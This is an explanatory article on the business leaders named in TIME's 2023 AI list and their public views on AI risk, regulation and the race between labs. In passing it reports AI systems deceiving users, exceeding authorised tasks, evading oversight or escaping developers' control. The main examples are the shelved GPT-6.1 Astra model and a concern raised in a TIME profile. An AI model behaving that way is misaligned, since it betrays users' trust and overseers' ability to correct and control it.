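# The Leaders on TIME's First AI List (2023): Who They Were and What They Said About Risk

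## The list, the 25 Leaders and their posts

The TIME100 AI is a list of the 100 people whom TIME, the American news magazine, considers most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME published the first edition on 7 September 2023. It divided the list into four sections (Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers) and gave each entry a short profile. The Leaders section has 24 entries for 25 people because the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei share one. All 25 ran companies, held senior jobs in them, did science for them or invested in them.

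The other sections are more mixed. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) lists the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the musician Grimes among the Innovators, alongside founders of start-ups. The Shapers are officials, policy staff, campaigners and critics. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, noted in *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) that its founder, Stuart Russell, was among the Thinkers.

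### How TIME chose the names

Sam Jacobs (2023), TIME's editor in chief, wrote in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that the selection took months. Editors and reporters gathered recommendations from dozens of sources and cut hundreds of nominations down to the final group. They interviewed nearly everyone on the list. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said the magazine wanted industry leaders at the front of the AI boom, outsiders working on AI ethics, and people trying to use AI on social problems.

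TIME (2023) added in its press release that it had asked industry leaders and other experts for nominations, so the industry had some hand in naming its own most influential members. Neither Jacobs nor the press release gave a scoring rule or a definition of influence. The list is an editorial judgement. It is decent evidence of whom well-informed journalists took seriously in the summer of 2023, but much weaker evidence of who had the most power over the technology.

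TIME also used judgement in deciding which section each person belonged in. It counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders across the whole list. Going by the titles on the roster, 16 of them were Leaders, so most were in other sections. Noam Shazeer, for example, ran the chatbot company Character.AI but appears as an Innovator.

### The moment, and the Statement on AI Risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than a year before the list came out. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. It runs on a model, a program that has learned its abilities from very large amounts of data. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and TIME (2023) still described it as the company's most powerful when the profiles appeared.

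Worry about the technology grew at the same time. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. Elon Musk signed it, but the executives of the major AI companies did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

Many of those executives did sign the next appeal. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared that concern. It checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Executives from Microsoft, OpenAI,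 Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but nobody in Meta's leadership did.

Signing commits a person to rather little, since the sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) remarked that the new text hardly had more nuance but had at least dropped the contentious call for a pause. That probably largely explains why company heads who had not signed in March could sign in May.

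### The 25 Leaders

Seven of the 25 Leaders appear among the signatories. The evidence that most of the others did not sign is less firm, because a 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety page displays only about 190 names above a button for more, while CIO Dive counted over 300 signatories on the day of release. "Not listed" in the table means absent from those 190 or so names. There is separate support for the absence of Musk, whom The Next Web (2023) called a "notable absentee", and of Clément Delangue, since CIO Dive found no signatories from his company, Hugging Face.

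| Leader | Post in September 2023 | Signed the Statement on AI Risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic (AI models) | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei | President, Anthropic | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI (AI models) | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive and co-founder, Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) | Yes |
| Robin Li | Chief executive, chairman and co-founder, Baidu (Chinese search engine) | Not listed |
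| Clément Delangue | Chief executive and co-founder, Hugging Face (platform for sharing AI models) | Not at release |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI (AI models) | Not at release |
| Raquel Urtasun | Chief executive and founder, Waabi (self-driving trucks) | Not listed |
| Alex Karp | Chief executive and co-founder, Palantir (data software for governments and firms) | Not listed |
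| Reid Hoffman | Entrepreneur and investor | Not listed |
| Greg Brockman | President and co-founder, OpenAI | Not listed |
| Marc Andreessen | Entrepreneur and investor | Not listed |
| Sandra Rivera | General manager, data center and AI group, Intel (chips) | Not listed |
| Aidan Gomez | Chief executive and co-founder, Cohere (language models for businesses) | Not listed |
| Daniel Gross | Entrepreneur and investor | Not listed |
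| Kai-Fu Lee | Chairman and chief executive, Sinovation Ventures (Chinese venture capital) | Not listed |
| Jaime Teevan | Chief scientist, Microsoft | Not listed |
| Andrew Ng | Founder, DeepLearning.AI (online courses) | Not listed |
| Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, Microsoft | Yes |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, president and co-founder, Nvidia (AI chips) | Not listed |
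| Clara Shih | Chief executive, Salesforce AI (AI arm of a business software company) | Not listed |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief executive and founder, Scale AI (training data) | Not listed |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive and co-founder, Inflection AI (chatbots) | Yes |
| Marc Raibert | Executive director, Boston Dynamics AI Institute (robotics research) | Not listed |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each have two people in the section. The first three were then the clearest examples of frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models of their day. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. Nobody in the section worked for Meta or Amazon.

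Six of the 25 Leaders, about a quarter, are women: Daniela Amodei, Ibrahim, Urtasun, Rivera, Teevan and Shih. TIME counted 41 women and nonbinary people on the whole list, so women and nonbinary people made up close to half of the 75 people outside the Leaders section.

TIME placed all the government officials on its list among the Shapers, and accounts that call any of them Leaders are mistaken. The press release may have caused some of the confusion, since it names several ministers and legislators as "on this year's list" without giving their sections.

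### Who signed, and why critics objected

Six of the eight Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but Suleyman was the only signatory among the 17 who worked elsewhere. Brockman and Teevan, the two at those four companies who did not sign, both had senior colleagues who did, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Musk was not among the signatories at release, although he had warned about AI for years and had signed the March letter. The Center for AI Safety does list two co-founders of his company xAI as signatories.

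Some critics thought the companies were acting in their own interest. According to the Los Angeles Times, the tech writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the center's funding was opaque and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had previously asked for rules and then gained a say when legislators wrote them. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the same newspaper, had argued two months before the Statement that talk of an apocalypse is good marketing for someone in Altman's position because it makes the product sound immensely powerful.

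This suspicion is reasonable for the companies, but it doesn't explain everyone else well. The philosophers and climate scientists who signed weren't selling chatbots, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google that spring so he could speak freely about the dangers.

The pattern of signatures among the Leaders fits self-interest and sincere concern about equally well. A company that already trains the strongest models stands to gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Its executives also see those models improve up close, often before the public does, so they might well be the most alarmed. The signatures alone don't show which motive mattered more, and many signatories may have had both. The executives' statements to TIME and their companies' later actions are better evidence.

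### Where some of them went

The largest documented change is at Google DeepMind, which Hassabis no longer runs. In August 2026 Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff in which Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead the lab. Kavukcuoglu had been its chief technology officer and was not one of the 2023 Leaders. His title is senior vice president, not chief executive, but he reports directly to Pichai and oversees the Gemini models, the Gemini app and frontier research.

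Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. In his message, he presented the move as his own decision, which would free him from daily management to work on the larger questions around advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described it as part of a restructuring after model delays and several prominent departures, which is compatible with Hassabis's account.

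Ibrahim has changed jobs too, within the same company. AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) lists her as chief AI readiness officer, a role that involves preparing institutions and societies for advanced AI. Royle (2026) still placed her at Google DeepMind in August. Neither of the lab's two Leaders still holds the post for which TIME named them.

Leadership at OpenAI and Anthropic looks more stable, though the evidence is older. Brockman was still president of OpenAI in November 2025, when *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) described his part in the company's data center plans. Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei* showed the siblings still in their original posts in 2025.

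Several other Leaders changed employers. Suleyman left Inflection for Microsoft in March 2024. Meta, which had nobody in the Leaders section in 2023, hired Shih from Salesforce later in 2024 and Wang and Gross in the summer of 2025. For everyone else, the table gives only the post held in September 2023, which may be out of date.

### TIME's own interests

Jacobs told readers that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups. Salesforce, where Marc Benioff was chief executive, had also invested in AI companies. Jacobs added that TIME had disclosed these investments where relevant.

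At least four of the Leaders came from companies that TIME's owner, Benioff, either ran or had a stake in through Salesforce. Shih ran Salesforce's AI division. In her profile, TIME noted that Benioff owned the magazine and reported that Salesforce was investing in start-ups "from Anthropic to Hugging Face". The two Amodeis were from Anthropic, and Delangue was from Hugging Face. Salesforce was also a partner of OpenAI.

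Companies in the industry sponsored the events around the list. TIME announced a dinner with Meta as presenting partner, a series of talks at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, and another talk that Intel would present. One of the Leaders, Sandra Rivera, was an Intel executive.

None of this is evidence that money bought anyone a place. Anthropic would have been on almost any such list in 2023, and no Meta employee was among the Leaders even though Meta was a sponsor. Shih's case is harder to judge from outside, because many large software companies had executives in charge of AI and TIME did not explain how it compared them. The connection is a reason to treat her inclusion as weak evidence of influence.

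### Reading the profiles

A profile contains both its subject's recorded views, meaning those the article quotes or reports, and the reporter's own comments. The two are easy to confuse, and doing so can attribute a journalist's worry or confidence to an executive.

In Brockman's TIME profile, the reporter, Will Henshall, observed that OpenAI had faced criticism for releasing models despite potential harms. This is Henshall's background, not a concession by Brockman. Brockman then argued that a company makes AI safe by releasing stronger models step by step and fixing problems as they appear. Henshall paraphrases part of this argument, but it counts as Brockman's recorded view because Henshall attributes it to him. The description of Brockman in the same sentence as a start-up engineer "to his core" is Henshall's comment.

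A hasty reader could misread the profile of Shih in the same way. The warning that chatbots sometimes make things up comes from the reporter. Shih is quoted making a milder remark, that customers' first question is how to use generative AI safely.

The Leaders often used two technical terms, alignment and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act on the aims and values that people intend it to have. TIME (2023) explained it in the Amodeis' profile as making sure that AI systems are "aligned" with human values. AGI has no agreed definition, but TIME used the term in Brockman's profile for a system that can match human performance on all cognitive tasks. Several of the Leaders were openly trying to build AGI.

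## What the heads of the frontier labs said about risk

Eight of the Leaders were building, or had just set out to build, the most capable general AI models: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at OpenAI, Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim at Google DeepMind, Elon Musk at xAI, and Mustafa Suleyman at Inflection AI. Most of them had said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. Altman and Dario Amodei gave the clearest reasons for building it anyway, and events over the past three years are relevant to both men's reasons.

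### Altman and Brockman: release in small steps

Altman believes that people can cope with increasingly powerful AI as long as companies release it safely and incrementally. "We can manage this," he says in his TIME profile. The quotation comes from a May 2023 interview for a longer TIME feature, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Is Pushing Past Doubts on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which includes an example of what he meant. AI can copy a person's voice, so people can no longer trust a voice on the phone. Altman expected them to respond with code words, or with cryptographic keys that prove who is calling.

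Brockman called the decision to release models one after another the most important in OpenAI's history. He asked TIME to imagine a company that builds AGI and has never deployed anything before. "Are you gonna get that right?" he said, and he thought the answer was obviously no.

Gradual release works only if a model's faults show up soon after release, the faults are small enough to survive, and people have time to fix them before the next model arrives. In Altman's profile, the reporter Billy Perrigo, not Altman, asks what happens when AI systems can make complex plans, deceive their users and operate without human oversight. Perrigo also writes that computer scientists don't know how to constrain such systems reliably. Deception is a particular problem for Altman's argument, because a deceptive model could hide the faults that gradual release is supposed to expose.

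Perrigo also wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had proved Altman right, "at least so far". That was a fairly easy test, because neither model could do the things Perrigo worried about.

Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for everyone", which the TIME feature quoted. He told the magazine that no bunker would help anyone if AGI went wrong. He called himself very optimistic but prepared for things to go "super wrong at any point".

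### The Amodeis: set an example

All seven founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei told TIME (2023) that he hoped Anthropic's existence "causes other organizations to become more like us", and called this part of the company's "theory of change", its account of how its work leads to the result it wants. He didn't explain the mechanism there. Presumably a company with a competitive product can show that safety work is practical, and staff, customers and regulators then press its rivals to match it. This strategy requires Anthropic to stay competitive, so it has to keep building models about as powerful as the ones it worries about.

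According to the profile, both siblings believe their approach is safer and more responsible than that of other leading labs. The remark about influence is Dario's alone, and the profile includes no separate view on risk from Daniela. Henshall, Perrigo and colleagues (2023) observed that the two talked less than other prominent AI figures about the good AI might do. In October 2024, Dario published a long essay on the benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*.

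TIME credited Anthropic with work on two safety methods. The first, interpretability, is the attempt to read a model's internal workings, which TIME compared to a brain scan. A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, so an engineer can't just look up why it gave an answer. Researchers record the activity inside the model, look for patterns that go with particular ideas, and strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. Researchers hope to catch a model whose text misrepresents what is going on inside it.

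The second method, Constitutional AI, trains a model using written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. Later the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and those choices guide further training. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the answers. An advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read and object to them, but a model may not follow them in situations its training didn't cover.

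Asked about Anthropic, Brockman told TIME that it and OpenAI were "pursuing very similar strategies". This was true at least in broad outline, since both companies trained frontier models, sold access to them and spent some of their resources on safety research.

### Hassabis, Ibrahim, Musk and Suleyman

Hassabis put more weight than Brockman on what happens before a release. In January 2023, TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023) reported that he advised against moving fast and breaking things. Two months later, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) quoted him as saying that developers must be "brave" and also responsible about analysing benefits and risks "every time" they release something. The two differed more in emphasis than in principle, since OpenAI also tested its models before release, but Brockman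 expected to learn the most important lessons afterwards.

He had also signed the Statement on AI Risk. When he had to explain later that year how that fitted with his optimism, he said in The Guardian's *The great debate* (2023) that he was "not in the pessimistic camp", or he wouldn't be working on AI. The two positions are consistent, because a person can think a disaster is unlikely and still want governments to treat it as a priority.

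Ibrahim's signature on the same statement is the clearest evidence of her view in 2023. Ten days after the statement appeared, TNW published *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), an interview with her about the lab's safety strategy. She was still concerned in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported her view that the odds of AI causing human extinction are not zero. The same article contrasted her views with some of the industry's grander predictions, including Musk's claim that money won't matter in 2036.

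Musk used the starkest language of the eight. TIME's *Elon Musk* quotes him telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that AI "has the potential of civilization destruction" and is more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or cars. He had invested in DeepMind but worried that Google would neglect safety once it bought the company in 2014, so he co-founded OpenAI. By 2023 he was calling OpenAI a "profit-maximizing demon from hell" and had started xAI. The reporter, Andrew Chow, called his views on AI's risks and rewards contradictory.

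Musk started xAI to have direct influence over AI and keep it from becoming dangerous. He argued that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported, because he thought a curious machine would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This is a weak basis for safety, because people harm plenty of things they are curious about. Critics also argued in Fortune that truth is hard to pin down. In July 2025 xAI apologised after its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler.

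Suleyman spent September 2023 promoting *The Coming Wave*, his book about how to contain AI and other powerful technologies. He told Marketplace (2023) that containment means always being able to slow a technology down or stop it completely. He also thought that a machine able to replicate human intelligence might be only three years away. That period ended in September 2026, and whether anyone had built such a machine by then depends on the definition of AGI.

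Suleyman was worried about future AI. "I don't think there's any real harm at this stage," he said in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), and he praised governments for moving faster than they ever had on a new technology. He told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that AI pursuing its own goals wouldn't be a problem for the next few years but might become one in eight to twelve. He wanted to plan containment early, while it was still possible.

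### The charge that they speed up the race

One objection is that each of these companies makes the danger worse by pushing the others to hurry, and the TIME feature on OpenAI gives decent evidence for it. After ChatGPT came out, Google declared an internal "Code Red" and merged its two AI labs, and Microsoft added $10 billion to the $3 billion it had already invested in OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the tech industry, said that AI's abilities were improving exponentially while safety measures improved only linearly. If he was right, small steps don't help much, because they come too quickly for people to adapt.

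Some of OpenAI's replies were weak because they didn't address whether its releases made other companies speed up. A spokesman objected that the phrase "arms race" was "a bit triggering for us", and Altman said he spent almost no time worrying about competition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave a better answer when he said that somebody has to push the technology forward as an "antidote to the bad use" of it.

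Anthropic's leaders at first took the objection more seriously. The company had an early version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, once the public had similar systems. In January 2026, Dario Amodei answered the objection in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that if one company stops, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast.

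Harris agrees with much of that. He told TIME that making OpenAI alone safer "wouldn't do anything", since everyone else would keep going, and he wanted the labs to coordinate. The disagreement is over whether a careful competitor makes coordination more likely. OpenAI's conduct in 2023 is evidence against this. While Altman was asking for regulation, he told reporters that the company might "cease operating" in the European Union because of its planned AI law. OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials against wording that would have put general-purpose models under the same rules as high-risk systems. Altman himself said people should be sceptical of any company calling for its own regulation.

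### OpenAI's promises since 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems far smarter than people acting in humanity's interest. TIME's profile of Altman credited the company with the promise, but described it as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, without those limits, and dated it to June.

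In announcing the pledge, OpenAI explained that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If so, Altman's argument has a limit, because at some point a company won't be able to learn what it needs to know just by releasing a model and watching. The superalignment team was supposed to have a solution by then.

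The team lasted less than a year. Its two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it with three years of the pledge still to run. The remaining researchers moved to other groups, and OpenAI continued to do alignment research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team never received close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune relied on anonymous sources, but their account is consistent with Leike's public complaint.

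The case of GPT-6.1 Astra reflects better on OpenAI. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

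This is roughly what Altman's condition of "safe" releases requires, and OpenAI gave something up to do it in a very competitive market. It also weakens the optimistic half of his argument. After nearly four years of releasing models and learning from each one, OpenAI still trained a flagship model that was too deceptive to release. It is good that testing revealed the problem, but OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself. The delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

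### Did other labs become more like Anthropic?

On 19 September 2023, twelve days after TIME published the list, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to requiring stronger safeguards as those abilities grew, and to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, built on a similar idea, that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both labs also published interpretability research in 2024 that resembled Anthropic's.

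It is harder to say how much of this was Anthropic's doing. Anthropic had developed its policy with help from ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and was promoting the same idea to the whole industry. Governments were also asking for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write them. Anthropic was the first big lab to have one, which probably made it awkward for the others not to, but they might well have ended up with something similar anyway.

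The policies have since become looser. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its central promise not to train a more capable model unless it had adequate safety measures in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors went ahead. The new version includes more public reporting on risks, but it commits Anthropic to delay only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

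Kaplan's reasoning is sensible if one accepts that a lone pause achieves nothing. But it is a serious problem for Amodei's hope that Anthropic's example would change its competitors, because their behaviour led Anthropic to change its position on the most demanding promise it ever made.

### Google and military work

When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he obtained a promise that its AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. By April 2025 that pledge was "no more", according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, among others.

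Google had made the policy change explicit that February by dropping its published commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-signed the blog post defending the new principles, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That argument can be persuasive, since the world did look more dangerous in 2025 than in 2014. But TIME also pointed out that Google had leverage over Hassabis, because his life's goal was to build AGI and only a few giant companies own the computing power it requires. The founders of the other labs also depend on outside money and chips, so their promises face much the same pressure.

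### What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis said in 2025 and 2026

Altman became more confident about the technology and less keen on licensing it. In May 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that an agency license the most powerful models. Two years later Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to require prior government approval for AI, as Cruz said Europe did, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". In June 2025 he wrote in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started", meaning the climb to AI far beyond human ability. He still put solving alignment first, ahead of making such AI cheap and widely available. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026 he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

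Amodei's warnings became more specific. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The figure is a judgement with no calculation that anyone could check, but few company heads would give such a number for their own product. *The Adolescence of Technology* then described the dangers at length, including AI systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons, and governments that use AI to seize or keep power. He thought stopping the technology was unrealistic and argued for transparency laws and limits on selling advanced chips to China, a position that has put him at odds with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

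Hassabis moved closest to the critics' view of the race. In June 2026, two months before he gave up running Google DeepMind, he told an audience at Stanford that AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, with geopolitical rivalry adding to the competition. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and wanted "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up with them. He expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. If he is right about the speed, society will have far less time to adapt than it would need for Altman's argument to hold.

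## What the investors and other executives said about risk

Few of the other 17 Leaders shared the lab heads' fear of catastrophe. Marc Andreessen, Andrew Ng, Aidan Gomez, Reid Hoffman and Marc Raibert thought it was overblown. Clément Delangue worried more about a handful of companies controlling AI, while Alexandr Wang and Alex Karp worried more about the United States losing its lead to a rival. Kai-Fu Lee feared misuse, and Jensen Huang complained about export controls. There is little evidence of what the remaining seven thought.

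### Andreessen's essay

On 6 June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk, Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that intelligence improves almost everything people do, and that AI can give everyone more of it. He wrote that every child could have a patient tutor, and every scientist, artist and head of government a capable assistant. He expected faster economic growth, new medicines and even wars with fewer deaths, because commanders would make better decisions.

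Andreessen then answered five common fears, starting with the fear that AI will kill everyone. He called this a category error. He argued that evolution shaped living things to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals of its own and no reason to kill anyone. He also complained that people who hold this fear offered no testable hypothesis and couldn't say what evidence would change their minds.

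He was just as dismissive of the fear that AI will ruin society through hateful or false output. He argued that once a company restricts some output, governments and campaigners press for more restrictions, and a small group ends up deciding what AI may produce for everyone else. He thought people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to be done. In his view, when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the money they save on other things, which creates new jobs. He also did not expect AI to enrich a few owners at everyone else's expense, since the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible.

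Andreessen conceded the fifth fear, that bad people will use AI to do bad things. But he said that most of those things are already crimes, and that governments and companies can use AI for defence too. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI. He wanted big companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could. He also wanted open-source AI, which anyone can download and change, to spread without legal barriers.

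He explained the support for regulation with an old story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it did harm, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. He said the bootleggers of AI were chief executives who hoped for a government-approved cartel that would protect them from start-ups and free software.

The weakest part of Andreessen's argument is the claim that software can't have goals in any sense that matters. A chess program has no survival instinct, yet it defends its king because losing the king means losing the game. An AI agent might evade its overseers for a similar reason, if they stand in the way of its task. Frontier models have occasionally escaped their developers' control, as R&D World reported, and the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also fits poorly with his view. His question about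 evidence was better, because in mid-2023 there were few agreed tests for when a model had become dangerous. The labs' later safety policies were partly an attempt to supply some.

Andreessen had a large financial stake in the answer. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from The Information cited in his TIME profile. These investments totaled hundreds of millions of dollars. TIME added that he had used his prominence to campaign against regulation that might restrict these companies. By his own test, that makes him a possible bootlegger too. It doesn't make him wrong, and his firm might also have profited from the cartel he was warning about, since it had invested in OpenAI.

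Marc Andreessen became more strident after the list came out. In October 2023 he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder".

### Ng, Gomez, Hoffman and Raibert

Ng had the strongest scientific record of the doubters. He co-founded Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, was chief scientist of Baidu's AI group, and taught Altman machine learning at Stanford, as SiliconANGLE (2023) noted. His reaction to the extinction warnings was "I don't get it", according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. A few months later Clara Shih, another of the Leaders, interviewed him for *The Next Big Questions in AI Research with Andrew Ng*, an episode of the Salesforce podcast Ask More of AI. He told her he saw no plausible way for AI to cause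 human extinction, though humans might cause their own extinction.

Ng also argued on Twitter in 2023 that pandemics, climate change and asteroids could kill a large part of humanity, that AI would help to solve all of them, and that anyone who wants humanity to survive should therefore want AI to go faster. Hoffman has argued along similar lines. Weighing AI's risks against the risks it could reduce is sensible, but the result depends on how large each risk is. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. If the chance from AI is even one in a thousand, asteroids are no reason to hurry. Pandemics are a better reason, although AI might also help someone to start one.

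Gomez thought the debate about AI causing human extinction was itself harmful. In June 2023 he called it an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). He was more worried about fake social media accounts that nobody can tell from real ones.

Two political scientists, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, later tested whether talk of extinction crowds out such concerns. In experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about existential risk and others headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Gomez's complaint therefore looks mistaken as a claim about the public, though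 he could still be right about legislators, who have limited time.

Hoffman was an early investor in OpenAI and had co-founded Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the Statement. Six days after TIME published its list, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as 'foolish'* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he considered calls for a halt "anti-humanist" as well as foolish. *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported that he told a Fortune conference that December not to "fumble the future" by overthinking the risks, which he treated as speed bumps.

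Reid Hoffman was more moderate than Andreessen. In *Superagency*, his January 2025 book with Greg Beato, he distinguished "zoomers", who want full speed and no regulation, from "bloomers" like himself, who are optimistic but think that developers should give many people access to AI and correct it as they go. His position is close to Altman's argument for gradual release and has the same weakness. *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that when an interviewer raised Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that month, Hoffman compared the risk to driving to the airport. The comparison isn't very good, because a driver accepts a small risk for himself and his passengers, on roads with speed limits, while an AI developer would be accepting it for everyone.

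Raibert told TIME's Kluger that AI is in its toddlerhood, and that nobody would refuse to teach a one-year-old for fear of what the child might do one day. That is true, but the analogy leaves out that parents also keep toddlers away from the stove and have about 17 years before the child is an adult. Raibert did take nearer problems seriously. He acknowledged that robots will take some jobs, though this didn't put him off, and he was assembling a team to work on ethics.

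### Delangue and open models

In the interview TIME published as his profile, Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued against leaving AI to the frontier labs. The reporter suggested that advanced AI might be safer with fewer big players, because a few are easier to control closely. "If you look at society," he replied, "the biggest risk is actually to have power and understanding concentrated" in few hands.

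He reasoned that companies may mean well but exist to make a profit, so the public needs outsiders who can check them. Regulators in particular can't understand, and so can't regulate, what they aren't allowed to see. If outside researchers can download a model, they can test it for bias or dangerous abilities without asking its maker's permission, and a government doesn't have to rely on the company's own account.

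TIME replied that openness also gives powerful AI to people who would abuse it. This is a serious problem. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs on its own computers can block users or withdraw the model, but it can't do either once thousands of people have copies. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, and a modest amount of extra training can often remove the safeguards.

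Delangue partly accepted this. He pointed out that developers on Hugging Face could share a model only with selected people, for example for research, and he wanted the platform to make releases safer. Controlled access would give regulators and researchers most of what he wanted them to have, while denying it to most criminals. But somebody has to choose who gets access, which restores some of the concentrated power he objected to. Delangue's case is strong for models that can't do much damage, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, and nobody has found an obvious cutoff.

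### Wang, Karp and the race with China

Wang came back from a trip to China in 2018 convinced that its AI ambitions were a threat to the United States. His parents were physicists at Los Alamos, where American scientists built the first atomic bombs, and he told TIME that he grew up aware of how important it was to have such technologies "to be able to deter your adversaries". If AI decides who wins wars, and an authoritarian government gets the best AI, then safety work in democracies may not matter much. Wang privately briefed members of Congress, and his company, Scale AI, won contracts with the Army, the Air Force and the Pentagon's AI office.

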